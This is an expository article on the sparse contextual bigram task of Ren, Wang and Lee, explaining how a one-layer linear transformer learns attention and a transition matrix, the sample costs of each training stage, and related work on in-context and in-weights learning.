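# Sparse contextual bigrams: how a linear transformer learns to retrieve tokens and apply stored knowledge

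## The prediction task and the simplified transformer that learns it

A language model assigns a probability to every token that might come next in a text. Tokens are the words or pieces of words that make up the model's fixed vocabulary. Nearly all current language models are transformers, neural networks whose central operation, attention, takes a weighted average over the tokens read so far. Some of the information needed for a good prediction is in the input, such as the name of a character who appeared a page earlier. The rest, such as grammar or the capital of Spain, must be stored in the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts.

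The sparse contextual bigram (SCB) is an artificial prediction task that requires a model both to retrieve tokens from the context and to apply stored knowledge. Yunwei Ren, Zixuan Wang and Jason D. Lee, all then at Princeton University, defined it in *Learning and Transferring Sparse Contextual Bigrams with Linear Transformers*, a paper for the 2024 NeurIPS conference on machine learning. They ask how a transformer learns to combine the two sources during training, and how many examples that takes. Nobody can write down the rule that generates real text, so researchers can't prove whether training recovers it. In SCB they choose the rule, so they can prove whether training recovers it and how many examples it needs.

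### From bigrams to sparse contextual bigrams

The task builds on the bigram model, one of the simplest language models, in which the next token depends only on the current one. With a vocabulary of N tokens, the model is an N-by-N table of probabilities called the transition matrix P. The entry P(n, m) is the probability that token n follows token m, so column m lists the probabilities of all the tokens that can follow m. (Textbooks on Markov chains, as such processes are called in mathematics, usually put these lists in rows.) In a long text generated this way, the token frequencies normally settle to fixed values. These values form the stationary distribution μ, which satisfies Pμ = μ, meaning that one more step leaves the frequencies unchanged.

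A bigram model fails on text that refers back. Ren and colleagues give the example of a text that has just reached the phrase "by Theorem 3.2". What comes next depends on the statement of that theorem, possibly pages earlier. Their extension lets the last token choose where to look. An input consists of T earlier tokens x₁, …, x_T and one last token, k. Each possible k has its own list of T weights, q_k(1), …, q_k(T), which sum to one and of which only a few are above zero. To produce the next token, the process draws one position according to these weights, reads the token there, and takes a single bigram step from it. Averaging over the draw gives

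Pr(next token = n | k, x₁, …, x_T) = q_k(1) P(n, x₁) + … + q_k(T) P(n, x_T).

The N lists of weights are the columns of a T-by-N matrix called the attention pattern. This matrix and P are all there is to learn. P is the global knowledge, which is the same for every input, while the attention pattern determines which part of the input matters.

Suppose the vocabulary has three tokens, a, b and c. Under P, b follows a, c follows b, and a follows c, each with probability 0.9, and each of the two other outcomes has probability 0.05. The last token puts weight ½ on each of two positions, which hold b and c. The next token is c with probability 0.9 if the draw falls on b, and a with probability 0.9 if it falls on c. The probability of a is therefore ½ × 0.05 + ½ × 0.9 = 0.475. The same calculation gives 0.05 for b and 0.475 for c.

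The last token alone carries no information about the next one. All input tokens are drawn independently from μ, so the token at whichever position the last token selects also follows μ. Since Pμ = μ, the next token does too. An ordinary bigram model, which uses only the last token, could therefore do no better than output the overall token frequencies.

### The linear transformer

An ordinary transformer represents each token as a vector, called an embedding, that also encodes the token's position. An attention layer multiplies these vectors by trained matrices to give every position a query, a key and a value. The dot product of one position's query and another's key is a score. The softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one, and the layer outputs the weighted average of the values. Feed-forward layers then process each position separately. Large models stack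 many attention and feed-forward layers, with several attention heads running in parallel in each attention layer.

Ren and colleagues keep one attention layer with one head, and use the attention weights directly, without softmax. This makes it a linear transformer. Their model is

F = V X A e,

which is easiest to read from the right. The vector e encodes the last token: it has N entries, with a one in the place of k and zeros elsewhere. The attention matrix A, which is T by N, turns e into its own k-th column, a list of T attention weights. X holds the earlier tokens in the same one-and-zeros form, one column per position, so multiplying by X adds up the weight that falls on each item of the vocabulary. The value matrix V, which is N by N, converts this tally into a prediction. Training adjusts V and A and nothing else.

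If A equals the attention pattern and V equals P, the transformer represents the true rule exactly. In the example, A e puts ½ on each of the two relevant positions, multiplying by X gives the tally (0, ½, ½) for a, b and c, and multiplying by P turns that into (0.475, 0.05, 0.475). For any input, the tally is a weighted sum of token vectors, and multiplying by P replaces each token vector with the matching column of P, which gives the SCB formula term by term. This doesn't show that training finds these values of A and V.

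A general linear transformer has the form V E (Eᵀ A E), where E holds the embeddings of tokens and positions. Ren and colleagues replace each of the three E's so that only the last token serves as a query, the attention weights depend on that token and on each position but not on the token at that position, and the output layer receives the tokens without their positions. This is equivalent to fixing certain blocks of the weight matrices at zero. They also merge the key and query matrices into the single matrix A, as many theoretical papers do, and leave out feed-forward layers. They concede that the model is very far from the transformers used in practice, but argue that softmax attention would behave similarly on this task.

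### Four assumptions and a simplified kind of text

The theorems hold under four conditions.

- (a) For every last token, at most Q positions have nonzero weight, and Q is much smaller than T.
- (b) For some constant C ≥ 1, every nonzero weight lies between 1/(CQ) and C/Q, and every token's stationary probability lies between 1/(CN) and C/N.
- (c) The transitions are not trivial: ‖P‖²_μ − ‖μ‖² ≥ ‖μ‖².
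- (d) The sequence is long: T ≥ (NQ)¹⁰.

Condition (b) rules out relevant positions that contribute very little and tokens that rarely occur. Natural language does not meet the requirement on tokens, since a few words are very common and most are rare.

In condition (c), ‖μ‖² is the sum of the squared entries of μ, and ‖P‖²_μ is the sum of squares of each column of P, averaged over the columns with weights μ. The left side then equals the average squared distance between the columns of P and μ. It would be zero if every column were equal to μ, because the next token would then have the same distribution whatever the model retrieved. The three-token example satisfies the condition. There, μ gives each token a third, so the left side is 0.815 − 0.333 = 0.482 and the right side is 0.333. The condition would fail if the 0.9 in P dropped below about 0.80.

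Condition (d), the most extreme, requires inputs of about 60 million positions when N = 3 and Q = 2, and 10²⁰ when N = 50, which is far longer than anyone would train on. The bound presumably helps the proof by clearly separating requirements that grow with T from those that grow only with N and Q.

The data differ from text in two further ways. First, the input tokens are independent of one another, so positions with zero weight are statistically unrelated to the next token. In real text, the neighbours of a relevant word would also correlate with the next token, and training would have to distinguish them from the relevant word. Second, the task stops after one new token. Ren and colleagues describe an extension that drops the first token, appends the new one and repeats the procedure, but they leave it to future work. It would make SCB a true language model, but it is a harder case because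 the tokens would no longer be independent.

### Retrieval by position, and the tasks that came before

Much of the earlier theory concerns a different kind of retrieval, the induction head. Given a context of the form "… a b … a", this circuit predicts b. It requires two attention layers. The first copies to each position the token just before it. The second finds a position whose copied token matches the last token in the context, and outputs that position's own token. Because the second layer searches by content, its attention shifts when the pair "a b" moves elsewhere in the context.

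In SCB, the last token determines which positions are relevant, regardless of which tokens are there. If a relevant token moves one place to the right, a perfectly trained model still reads the old position. The "by Theorem 3.2" example therefore fits SCB less well than it seems to, because a reader finds the theorem by its label, wherever it is printed, while in SCB the last token would have to point to the same positions in every document. With this simplification, one layer is enough, which makes the mathematics far more tractable.

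The mixture of global and local knowledge goes back to *Birth of a Transformer* (Bietti, Cabannes and colleagues, 2023). Its sequences come from a bigram model in which most transitions are the same everywhere, but a few trigger tokens are each assigned a new successor in every sequence and keep it throughout that sequence. The model has to infer that successor from the trigger's earlier occurrences. With a fixed set of triggers, a two-layer transformer predicted the successors with over 99% accuracy after their first appearance, while a one-layer transformer reached about 55%. The two-layer model learned the global bigrams first and developed the induction head later in training. The context in this task supplies part of the transition rule, whereas in SCB the rule is the same for every context, which supplies only the token the rule applies to.

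Nichani, Damian and Lee (2024), in *How Transformers Learn Causal Structure with Gradient Descent*, studied a task that nearly reverses what is fixed and what varies in SCB. Each sequence has its own randomly drawn transition matrix, which the model must estimate from that sequence. The links between positions, which determine the earlier position each token depends on, are the same in every sequence. They proved that gradient descent on a simplified two-layer transformer encodes these links in the first attention layer. When every token depends on the one immediately before it, the trained model is an induction head.

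The task most similar to SCB is sparse token selection, which Wang, Wei and colleagues (2024) simplified from earlier work in *Transformers Provably Learn Sparse Token Selection While Fully-Connected Nets Cannot*. The input is a row of T random vectors and a query that lists q of the positions, and the correct output is the average of the vectors at those positions. Wang and colleagues proved that a one-layer softmax transformer learns this task by gradient descent. SCB also involves retrieval by position, but its last token is only an arbitrary label for a set of positions, so the model must learn which set each label stands for, as well as a transition matrix to apply afterwards. With randomly generated position codes, their transformer also works on sequences longer than those it trained on, whereas the matrix A in SCB has one row per position and therefore none for position T + 1.

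Both proofs assume training on the population loss, the average error over infinitely many examples. Ren and colleagues instead count how many examples training needs, and find that training from scratch needs a great many at first and far fewer later.

### In-context and in-weights learning

Researchers often call it in-context learning when a model uses information from its input, and in-weights learning when it uses stored associations. Most of the literature treats the two as alternative ways to make a prediction. *Toward Understanding In-context vs. In-weight Learning* (2024) models them as separate predictors, with a gate that weighs one against the other. The gate favors the in-weights predictor where training data are plentiful and the in-context predictor where they are scarce.

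*Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* (Musat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2026) describes how the two compete during training in a two-layer transformer that can complete a word pair either from memory or by using an induction head to find the pair in its input. The transformer learns to use memory first. This removes the error on every example that memory can handle, and so removes the gradient those examples would have contributed to building the induction head. If a fraction f_r of queries involve rare tokens, and common tokens depart from their usual partner with frequency f_v, the gradient shrinks to f_r + (1 − f_r)f_v of its former size, which is 19% when both are 10%.

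Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, trained two-layer transformers on sequences from a finite set of Markov chains. When the set is large, the network uses an induction head to estimate the transition probabilities from the input. When the set is small, the network memorizes the chains and uses the input only to identify which one generated it. This second strategy resembles SCB in that the context determines which of the probabilities stored in the weights to use.

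Where a transformer stores knowledge depends on its architecture. Chen, Bruna and Bietti (2024), in *Distributional Associations vs In-Context Reasoning*, trained a two-layer transformer on a recall task in which a meaningless filler token replaced the right answer half the time. The feed-forward layers learned the filler, and the attention layers learned to find the answer. After the second feed-forward layer was removed, the model gave the right answer with probability of about 0.98. In a model without feed-forward layers, the association with the filler was stored in the attention layer's value matrix, where the SCB model also has to store P.

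In SCB neither kind of learning can replace the other, because the prediction is a product of the two matrices. If attention is spread evenly over a long input, the tally X A e is close to μ, so the output is also close to μ even when V equals the correct P. If every column of V equals μ, the output is μ whatever the attention weights are. Training from scratch starts with both matrices in these uninformative states.

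## Why training from scratch needs many samples at first

Ren and colleagues prove that gradient training can start from these uninformative matrices and still recover both P and the attention pattern. Their guarantee requires by far the most examples at the beginning, when the model predicts little more than the overall token frequencies.

Theorem 3.1 tracks two signals through training, α_V and α_A, which measure how far V and A have moved from their starting values (0) towards the truth (1). Stage 1 lasts until the larger signal reaches order 1/(QN), and poly(T) examples (some fixed power of T) are enough to get there. From then on, poly(N, Q, 1/ε, log T) examples are enough, where ε is the error allowed at the end. The error is the μ-weighted average squared distance between the columns of V and those of P, and the theorem bounds the same distance between A and the attention pattern.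 The guarantee holds with probability at least 1 − δ, and a smaller δ raises both sample counts.

After Stage 1, the input length T has little effect on the number of samples needed, since an input a thousand times longer adds only about 7 to log T. N and Q do not appear in the Stage 1 count because T is assumed to be at least (NQ)¹⁰, so a power of T covers any power of N and Q. Training takes poly(N, Q, 1/ε, log T) gradient steps in total, so the need for many samples early on comes from the size of the batches (the sets of examples over which each step averages) rather than the number of steps.

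### The starting point and the updates

At the start of training, every entry of A is 1/T, so attention is uniform, and every column of V is the stationary distribution μ. The model therefore outputs μ for every input. The loss on one example is half the squared distance between the model's output and the one-hot vector for the actual next token. Each step draws a batch of new examples, averages their gradients, and adjusts V and A slightly to reduce the loss.

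Ren and colleagues change the gradients before using them, a step they call preconditioning. Only examples that end in token k contribute to column k of A, and these make up a fraction μ_k of the data. The algorithm divides that column's gradient by μ_k so that the columns for rare and common tokens train at the same speed. It rescales the gradient of V in a similar way. It also removes any part of the update that would stop the columns of V and A from summing to one or would break the equation Vμ = μ. Entries can still become negative during training, so a column may not be a valid probability distribution. Stage 1 does not use the l1 regularization that matters later.

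The algorithm needs some information in advance. Ren and colleagues assume that μ is known, along with certain norms of P and of the attention pattern. Two quantities built from these norms recur below:

- K_P is the average squared distance between the columns of P and μ, which condition (c) keeps away from zero. It is at least of order 1/N.
- K_Q is the average squared distance between the columns of the attention pattern and uniform attention. It is at least of order 1/Q.

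Anyone with the data could estimate μ by counting tokens. K_P and K_Q are harder to justify as inputs, because they describe the matrices that training is supposed to find. They only set the step sizes, η/K_Q for V and η/K_P for A, which make the two signals grow at the same rate.

### Two signals that amplify each other

Suppose that every batch is infinitely large, so that each gradient equals its average over all possible examples. Training then follows what Ren and colleagues call the population process. Each update to V combines the difference between V and its starting value with the difference between P and that starting value. The first difference is zero at the start, so V first moves along the straight line from its starting value to P. Later updates add no new direction, so V stays on that line. By the same argument, A stays on the line from uniform attention to the attention pattern.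 With T = 5,000 and N = 3, the model has 15,009 weights, all of which can be described by two numbers, the positions of V and A on their lines.

Substituting these lines into the gradients gives the rule for each step:

α_V ← α_V + η_V K_Q (1 − α_V α_A) α_A + η_V (1 − α_V)/T

α_A ← α_A + η_A K_P (1 − α_V α_A) α_V

Here η_V and η_A are the two step sizes. α_A grows at a rate proportional to α_V, because shifting attention cannot change the output until V moves, so A receives no gradient before then. The growth rate of α_V has a main term proportional to α_A and an additional term of size 1/T, the drift. Under uniform attention, every position contributes 1/T to the tally of tokens, including the position that produced the next token. The tally is therefore very slightly correlated with the next token, which is enough to move V towards P. Once V has moved, A starts to move too, and α_V and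 α_A then speed up each other's growth.

With the step sizes η/K_Q and η/K_P, and while both signals are small, the rule simplifies to

α_V ← α_V + η α_A + η/(T K_Q)

α_A ← α_A + η α_V.

(The paper also prints a matrix version, which leaves out the previous values on the right-hand side. The text after it gives the drift as ηT/K_Q, where it should be η/(T K_Q).)

Adding the two lines shows that each step multiplies the sum of the signals by 1 + η and then adds the drift. With η = 0.01, T = 5,000 and K_Q = 0.5 (the value when each last token puts weight ½ on two positions), α_V is 0.000004 after one step and α_A is still zero. After t steps the sum is about (1.01^t − 1)/2,500. The drift contributes more than the feedback for about the first 70 steps, and less after that. The sum reaches 0.2, or about 0.1 for each signal, after about 625 steps. α_V stays ahead of α_A by at most 1/(T K_Q) =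 0.0004, so the two signals rise almost together.

With T = 50,000 the drift is ten times weaker. Exponential growth makes up a factor of ten in about 230 steps, so the sum reaches 0.2 after about 855 steps. The number of steps grows only with log T. This calculation is idealized because it leaves out the noise that every finite batch adds.

### Why the batch grows as the square of T

The feedback amplifies errors along with the drift. If the noise in the first few gradients outweighs the drift, the signals can start in the wrong direction, and the following steps enlarge that error. A longer input weakens the drift but does not weaken the noise in the same proportion.

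To control this, Ren and colleagues divide the error into noise along the straight line, which changes a signal directly, and noise in any other direction, which pushes V or A off its line. They define the signals of a real training run by the points on the two lines nearest to V and A, and track how far V and A are from those points.

The distance from a real run to the line is easier to control than the gap between each real step and the same step of the population process. Each update multiplies the old distance by a factor of at most one, so the distance grows only through fresh noise. It also affects the signals only weakly, slowing each by an amount proportional to the signal times the squared distance. Comparing the two processes step by step is the more obvious plan, but if a real run were slightly ahead or behind along the line, that gap would grow exponentially, just as the signal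 does.

The proof then proceeds by induction, assuming that both squared distances stay below a limit of order 1/T, with a constant that depends on N and Q. The sum of the signals then grows by a factor of at least 1 + η/2 per step, plus a quarter of the drift. Stage 1 therefore ends within a constant multiple of log(T K_Q)/η steps. If the batches are large enough, the noise cannot accumulate beyond the assumed limit in that time.

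Two requirements set the batch size, and both make it grow as T². The noise along the lines must stay below a quarter of the drift, which is of order 1/T. Averaging over B examples reduces noise by a factor of √B, so B must grow as T². In the example above, going from T = 5,000 to T = 50,000 adds only 230 steps, but each step requires a hundred times as many examples.

The other requirement concerns the noise off the lines, most of which comes from A. Each column of A has T entries, and the proof bounds the noise in each entry by a number that does not depend on T. The squared length of the whole error can then be of order T for a single example. It has to come down to order 1/T, and averaging over B examples divides it by B, which again gives T². (The lemma as printed asks for noise of length 1/T here, but its proof uses 1/√T, the value that leads to T².)

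Altogether, a batch of order

T² Q⁴ N⁵ / min(K_P³, K_Q³)

is enough at each step of Stage 1, up to logarithmic factors. In the three-token example, with two relevant positions and T = 5,000, this comes to almost 900 billion examples per step, before any constants. That T is also far below what condition (d) requires. In their own experiment with the same N, Q and T, Ren and colleagues used batches of 64.

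The bound therefore gives a sufficient but very generous batch size. One reason is that the proof uses the largest possible value of a gradient entry rather than its typical value. When all tokens are equally common, as in the three-token example, the preconditioned gradient of V at the first step is proportional to the random difference between the token frequencies in the input and μ. This difference is of order 1/√T, so a batch of about T examples reduces the noise to the size of the drift. The calculation covers only the first step, but it suggests that the required batch size may grow more slowly than T².

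### Whether the dependence on T is avoidable

Ren and colleagues conjecture that no polynomial-time method can avoid needing poly(T) samples, because the drift is the only source of information near the start. Either each step uses poly(T) new samples to make the drift visible, or training takes poly(T) small steps so that the errors cancel over time, which also requires poly(T) samples. This argument is informal and concerns one training method, and they give no proof. They leave open whether the first stage can use fewer samples.

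The conjecture can hold only for gradient training from an uninformative start. Taken as a claim about every polynomial-time algorithm, it is false, and a formula in their own appendix shows why. Among inputs that end in token k, the probability that position t holds token m and the next token is n equals

q_k(t) P(n, m) μ_m + (1 − q_k(t)) μ_n μ_m.

The two tokens are independent at irrelevant positions, where q_k(t) is zero. At relevant positions, q_k(t) is at least of order 1/Q, and the strength of the dependence does not change with T. A program could therefore count how often each pair of tokens occurs, for each last token and each position, and keep the positions where the tokens appear dependent. Checking all T positions without false alarms increases the number of examples needed by only a factor of log T. The program could then estimate both P and the weights from the counts at the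 relevant positions. For a fixed accuracy, this procedure needs poly(N, Q, log T) examples and runs in time roughly proportional to T.

A method that examines one position at a time can thus find the information easily. At initialization, however, the model uses only the average over all positions, and the relevant positions account for 1/T of the total. The transfer result shows that a pretrained V removes this obstacle.

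Later work has found the same kind of slow start in other models. *The emergence of sparse attention* (Zucchet, D'Angelo and colleagues, 2025) studies a task in which the input is T random vectors with d entries each, and the correct output is a fixed matrix times the last vector. Its simplified model has one attention score per position, a softmax and a trained output matrix. The training of this model also reduces to two numbers, one for the output matrix and one for the attention. Both start at zero, the one for the output matrix changes first, and the two then reinforce each other. The loss stays almost flat for a long time and then drops sharply.

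In this model, the length of the plateau is proportional to T√d times a logarithm, and a fit to simulations gave T^0.99 d^0.49. The plateau grows much faster with T than the log T steps of the linear transformer because of the softmax. When attention is nearly uniform, a small increase in one position's score raises its weight by only about 1/T as much, so the feedback weakens as T grows. The analysis uses the expected loss, so it measures training time without sampling noise. It does not give a minimum number of examples, and the conjecture remains open.

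Zucchet and colleagues also trained ordinary two-layer transformers on a version of the task in which the relevant position varies and an extra input feature marks it. The plateau grew as T^0.80. On a recall task, where the context lists pairs of tokens and the model must return the partner of a given token, it grew as the number of pairs to the power 2.25. They suggest that this exponent is so high because two attention layers have to become sparse together. The exponents are specific to the architectures and optimizers used, but in each case the delay in learning grew much faster than logarithmically with input length.

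Repetition in the data shortened the delay. When the relevant vector appeared B times in the input, the plateau in the simplified model was B times shorter. Showing one particular vector at the relevant position in many different examples also helped, because the output matrix learned that direction early and the attention could then learn too. But the formula for the plateau contains the factor T even if that vector appears every time. On the recall task, repetition within the context made learning up to four times faster, and repetition across examples made it up to twice as fast, although too much repetition led to strategies that failed on data without it. SCB draws its input tokens independently, so it has no systematic repetition of either kind. Real text has a lot of repetition, so the first stage may need fewer samples in practice than it does in SCB.

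The slow start depends on training both parts of the model. In *One-Layer Transformers are Provably Optimal for In-context Reasoning and Distributional Association Learning*, Nguyen and Nguyen-Tang (2025) analyzed a one-layer linear transformer that must find a trigger word in its context and output the word after it. In the noiseless version, they fix the value matrix at a useful setting and train one attention strength per trigger word, and the loss falls exponentially from the first step. Their design already directs attention to the words that follow the trigger, so training does not have to search T positions. The result therefore does not test the conjecture.

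*Asymptotics of SGD in Sequence-Single Index Models and Single-Layer Attention Networks* (Arnaboldi, Loureiro and colleagues, 2025) gives the closest results on sample counts. It studies a softmax attention layer in which a single trained vector of d entries produces both the queries and the keys. Training uses each example once, so the number of steps equals the number of examples. The vector starts in a random direction, nearly perpendicular to the correct one. As in SCB, reaching a modest alignment takes at least as many examples as all the training that follows. This first stage takes of order d examples for the easiest targets, d log² d for the next easiest, and a higher power of d for harder ones. That power depends on the lowest-degree term in a polynomial expansion of the target.

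These results are stated in terms of d, with d much larger than the sequence length. SCB has the opposite proportions, since its sequence length T is at least (NQ)¹⁰. In one of their examples, longer sequences even increase the benefit of attention. A network that shares its weights across positions learned faster than one with separate weights for each position, by a factor that grew as the square of the length. Every position in that example carries information about the answer, whereas at most Q of the T positions do in SCB.

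## How sparse attention is learned once a signal exists

When Stage 1 ends, the larger of the two signals is of order 1/(QN), far above the drift of order 1/T that started the process. This increase alone doesn't let training tolerate much more noise or use a batch size that depends only on N and Q, because the noise in the T entries of each column of A still adds up, as it did in Stage 1.

Suppose T = 5,000 and the last token puts weight ½ on each of two positions. An error of 0.01 in one entry of its column is negligible beside a weight of ½. But errors of that size in all 5,000 entries, with random signs, form a vector of length 0.01 × √5,000 ≈ 0.71, the same length as the true column. The 4,998 irrelevant positions would then affect the tally of tokens about as much as the two relevant ones. Averaging alone can keep the total error small only if the batch grows with T. V has just N² entries,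 so its gradient does not cause this problem.

Ren and colleagues use the sparsity of the attention pattern to keep gradient noise from adding up across irrelevant positions. A moderate batch is enough to estimate each entry of the gradient separately, and a regularization step then discards the noise at those positions.

### Estimating each position separately

While V and A are on their straight lines, the average gradient raises the weight a_k(t) that last token k gives to position t in proportion to

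μ_k α_V K_P (q_k(t) − α_V a_k(t)).

At a relevant position, this quantity is of order α_V K_P/(NQ) until the weight nears its final value. At an irrelevant position, q_k(t) is zero and a_k(t) is about 1/T, so the quantity is close to zero. The two kinds of position can be distinguished as long as the noise in each entry is smaller than the gap between these values.

On a single example, each entry of the gradient is at most of order N in magnitude. By a standard inequality for averages of bounded quantities, the chance that a given entry, averaged over a batch of B examples, differs from its expected value by more than ξ is at most 2 exp(−ξ²B/N²). The gradient has one entry for each of the NT entries of A, so the chance that at least one of them is off by more than ξ is at most NT times this bound. The bound falls exponentially with B, so about N² log(NT)/ξ² more examples offset the factor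 NT.

With ξ set to half the gap, a batch of order N⁴Q² log(NT)/(α_V² K_P²) separates relevant from irrelevant positions. The proof also needs accurate gradients at the relevant positions, with a relative error of order ε/(QN²). This raises the batch size in Lemma E.3 to order

N⁸ Q⁴ log(NT) / (ε² α_V² K_P²).

For the three-token example with T = 5,000, α_V = 0.1 and ε = 0.1, the formula gives about 43 billion examples per step, ignoring constant factors. This is no more practical than the Stage 1 bound, but it grows much more slowly with T. At T = 50,000 it rises to 54 billion, whereas the Stage 1 bound becomes a hundred times larger. The number of examples needed per step also falls by a factor of a hundred as α_V rises from 0.1 to 1 during training.

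### How the update removes irrelevant positions

Before Stage 2, the algorithm rounds A once. It sets every weight below a threshold of order 1/(Q²N) to zero and spreads the missing weight evenly over all T positions. Relevant weights are above the threshold by then and irrelevant ones are below it, so this rounding already identifies the relevant positions exactly. But each new gradient would add noise at all T positions again. Every update of A in Stage 2 therefore has three steps:

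1. The gradient step changes each weight according to the batch gradient, as in Stage 1.
2. The proximal step sets weights between −λ and λ to zero and subtracts λ from larger ones. This carries out l1 regularization, which adds a penalty proportional to the sum of the absolute weights.
3. The projection step adds the same amount to all T weights in a column so that they sum to one again.

In one example, both signals are 0.1, the step size is 0.005, λ is 0.00001, and T is 60 million, roughly the length that condition (d) requires here. Each relevant position starts with a weight of about 0.05. The gradient step raises it to about 0.05025, and the proximal step lowers it to 0.05024. An irrelevant position starts at 0.000000015. If the batch is large enough to keep the noise at that position below λ, the proximal step sets its weight to zero, and the projection step restores it to about 0.000000015.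 All irrelevant positions end the update with the same weight, so their errors cannot accumulate.

The proximal step acts on the weights rather than the gradients, so it keeps a relevant position near the end of training, when that position's gradient approaches zero but its weight is large. The step also introduces a bias, since every relevant weight loses λ at each update. Ren and colleagues choose λ of order εK_P/(Q²N³), small enough to keep this bias within the error that the proof allows.

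With the noise under control, the signals follow the population dynamics and reinforce each other. The distances of V and A from their lines also shrink, slowly at first while the signals are small. Once the signals are close to 1, each step multiplies the squared distances by about e^(−η), apart from new noise, so errors left over from Stage 1 do not limit the final accuracy. At the end of Stage 2, both signals are between 0.9 and 1.1.

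### Rounding the attention matrix

The signals tend to stop at slightly different values, for instance α_A = 1.1 and α_V = 0.91. Apart from terms of order 1/T, the model's predictions depend on the signals only through their product, which is about 1 here, so the loss is almost as low as at the ground truth. The main term in both update rules contains the factor 1 − α_V α_A, which is then nearly zero. If both signals are too low or too high, this term corrects them together, but it does not reduce the difference between them. Only the drift reduces that difference, which would take hundreds of thousands of steps with T = 5,000, K_Q = 0.5 and η = 0.01.

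Stage 3 removes the difference by keeping the weights in A that exceed a threshold of order 1/Q, setting the rest to zero and dividing each column by its sum. For example, two relevant weights of 0.45 in a column both become 0.5. The remaining error in A depends on A's distance from the line and hardly at all on α_A, provided that α_A is within 0.1 of 1. The algorithm then freezes A and trains only V, without regularization. This is an ordinary least-squares problem, and V reaches the target accuracy in about log(1/ε)/η steps.

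Ren and colleagues acknowledge that training in several manually separated stages is non-standard. They made some of these changes to standard training to deal with problems specific to linear transformers, and others to simplify the analysis. The end of Stage 1 is also hard to identify in practice, because the proof defines it by the size of the signals, and measuring them requires P and the attention pattern, which are unknown in a real application. A user would have to choose the switching time by trial and error.

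### Experiments on synthetic data

The main experiment uses a randomly drawn transition matrix with N = 3, Q = 2 and T = 5,000. Training lasts 1,000 steps with batches of 64. The first 400 steps use a learning rate of 0.01 and bring both signals to about 0.1. Ren and colleagues then compare proximal gradient descent, with a learning rate of 0.005 and λ = 0.00001, to plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which leaves out the proximal step.

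Proximal gradient descent followed by normalization comes close to the true matrices. SGD is unstable at the same learning rate of 0.005. Under SGD, the distance of A from its line keeps growing until it exceeds the signal, and normalizing A at the end does not recover the attention pattern. V stays close to its line under both methods, so the error is in A, the matrix with T rows, as the theory predicts.

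SGD learns too slowly at a learning rate of 0.001, but this is weaker evidence for regularization because the run would have been too short even without noise. According to the signal equations, 600 steps raise the signals from 0.1 to about 0.9 at a rate of 0.005, but only to 0.18 at 0.001. SGD would need about 3,000 steps at the lower rate to get as far, and the experiment does not show whether it would succeed with that many.

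Many pairs of matrices give nearly the same predictions, and regularization slowly moves A away from the true pattern after the loss has levelled off. Eventually the loss rises a little too. Ren and colleagues therefore stop the regularized method early and normalize before the distortion becomes serious.

They also compute the final V directly instead of training it on samples. After normalizing A, they solve for the V that minimizes the population loss, which requires knowing the true P. If A equals the attention pattern, this V is exactly P. An accurate final V therefore confirms that A is accurate, but it does not test Stage 3 training.

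In runs with N up to 20 and T up to 5,000, the regularized method again recovered the truth almost perfectly, while SGD performed poorly. For N = 100 and N = 500 with T = 100,000, Ren and colleagues simulated the equations for the signals and the distances from the lines instead of generating sequences. They added Gaussian noise with variance inversely proportional to the batch size. The regularized simulation stayed close to the lines, while the SGD errors grew quickly. These simulations show what the equations imply for larger problems, but not whether gradients from real batches would behave the same way.

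The theorem covers none of these settings, because the inputs are much shorter than condition (d) requires, by a factor of about 12,000 in the main experiment. Lemma E.3 also requires the accuracy ε to be between a multiple of Q²N³/√T and 0.1. At T = 5,000, the lower limit is about 1.5 before constants, so the lemma may not apply to any value of ε.

The published λ is hard to reconcile with the explanation of the proximal step. With T = 5,000 and signals near 0.1, the projection step gives each irrelevant position a weight of about 0.9/5,000 = 0.00018, which is above λ = 0.00001. Under the update as printed, the proximal step would mostly subtract λ from these weights without setting them to zero, and the projection step would add nearly the same amount back. A λ above 0.00018 would set them to zero, but it would also cancel most of the growth at relevant positions, which gain only about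 0.00025 per step at this point. This conflict does not arise in the proof, where T is so large that 1/T is far below λ. The code behind the experiment may have used a slightly different update.

Training worked with far less data than the bounds require. Stage 1 used 400 × 64 = 25,600 examples, while its bound includes a factor of T², or 25 million, for each step. The first hundred steps, when the drift matters most, used 6,400 examples. This is close to the T = 5,000 or so estimated to be enough to reveal the drift, based on the noise in the first gradient of V. However, both methods diverged with batches smaller than 64.

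### Comparison with softmax attention

Ren and colleagues argue that a softmax transformer would behave much like their linear one on this task, with a first stage that needs many samples and a later stage that needs far fewer. It would also need no explicit regularization, because softmax suppresses noise at irrelevant positions.

Their argument considers a single column of attention weights, a, which should put all its weight on the first position. They write this case as N = 1, which must mean one possible last token, since a vocabulary of one token would leave nothing to predict. In the softmax model, training adjusts scores, and softmax converts them into the weights a. A small change in the scores changes the weights by J times that change, where J is the matrix diag(a) − aaᵀ. The gradient with respect to the scores also contains a factor J, so one step of gradient descent changes the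 weights by approximately J² times the step that the linear model would take.

When attention is uniform, J² is 1/T² times the projection that the linear model uses to keep its columns summing to one, so the two models move in the same direction at different speeds. Once the first position has a substantial weight a₁ and the others have weights of order 1/T, the leading entry of J² is about a₁²(1 − a₁)². (The paper prints a₁(1 − a₁), the corresponding entry of J, but the conclusion still holds.) With a₁ = 0.1 and T = 5,000, the effective learning rate at the first position is about 250,000 times the rate at any other. Noise at the other positions then has almost no effect, much as after the proximal step. Ren and colleagues chose l1 regularization partly to imitate this behavior.

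The change in speed matters more than their phrase "up to a change in learning rates" suggests. In the linear model, the signals grow at a rate proportional to the square root of the product of the step sizes for attention and V. Dividing the attention step size by T² without changing the one for V makes this growth T times slower, which matches the long plateau in the softmax model of Zucchet and colleagues. Even a softmax model trained with small batches would therefore use at least on the order of T examples before attention became sparse, which supports the claim that the first stage requires many examples.

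A learning rate T² times higher would restore the speed at the start, but would be far too high once attention concentrated. Adam, the usual optimizer for transformers, rescales each weight's gradient by its recent size, which may partly compensate for the slow start. When Zucchet and colleagues replaced Adam with SGD in their two-layer transformers, the plateau became much longer and lengthened faster as the task got harder.

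Ren and colleagues compared a softmax and a linear model by training both on the same SCB task with T = 50, N = 10 and Q = 2. The two models learned similar attention patterns and value matrices and reached about the same loss, which shows that they can find much the same solution on a short input. The experiment did not measure how many samples each stage needs or how that number changes with T.

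Later work supports parts of the comparison. *Transformers Trained via Gradient Descent Can Provably Learn* (2026) analyzes a softmax layer in which, as in the SCB model, the attention scores depend only on positions and the value matrix acts only on the tokens. In one task, the layer must find the relevant group of variables, which is the same in every example, and take that group's inner product with a fixed vector.

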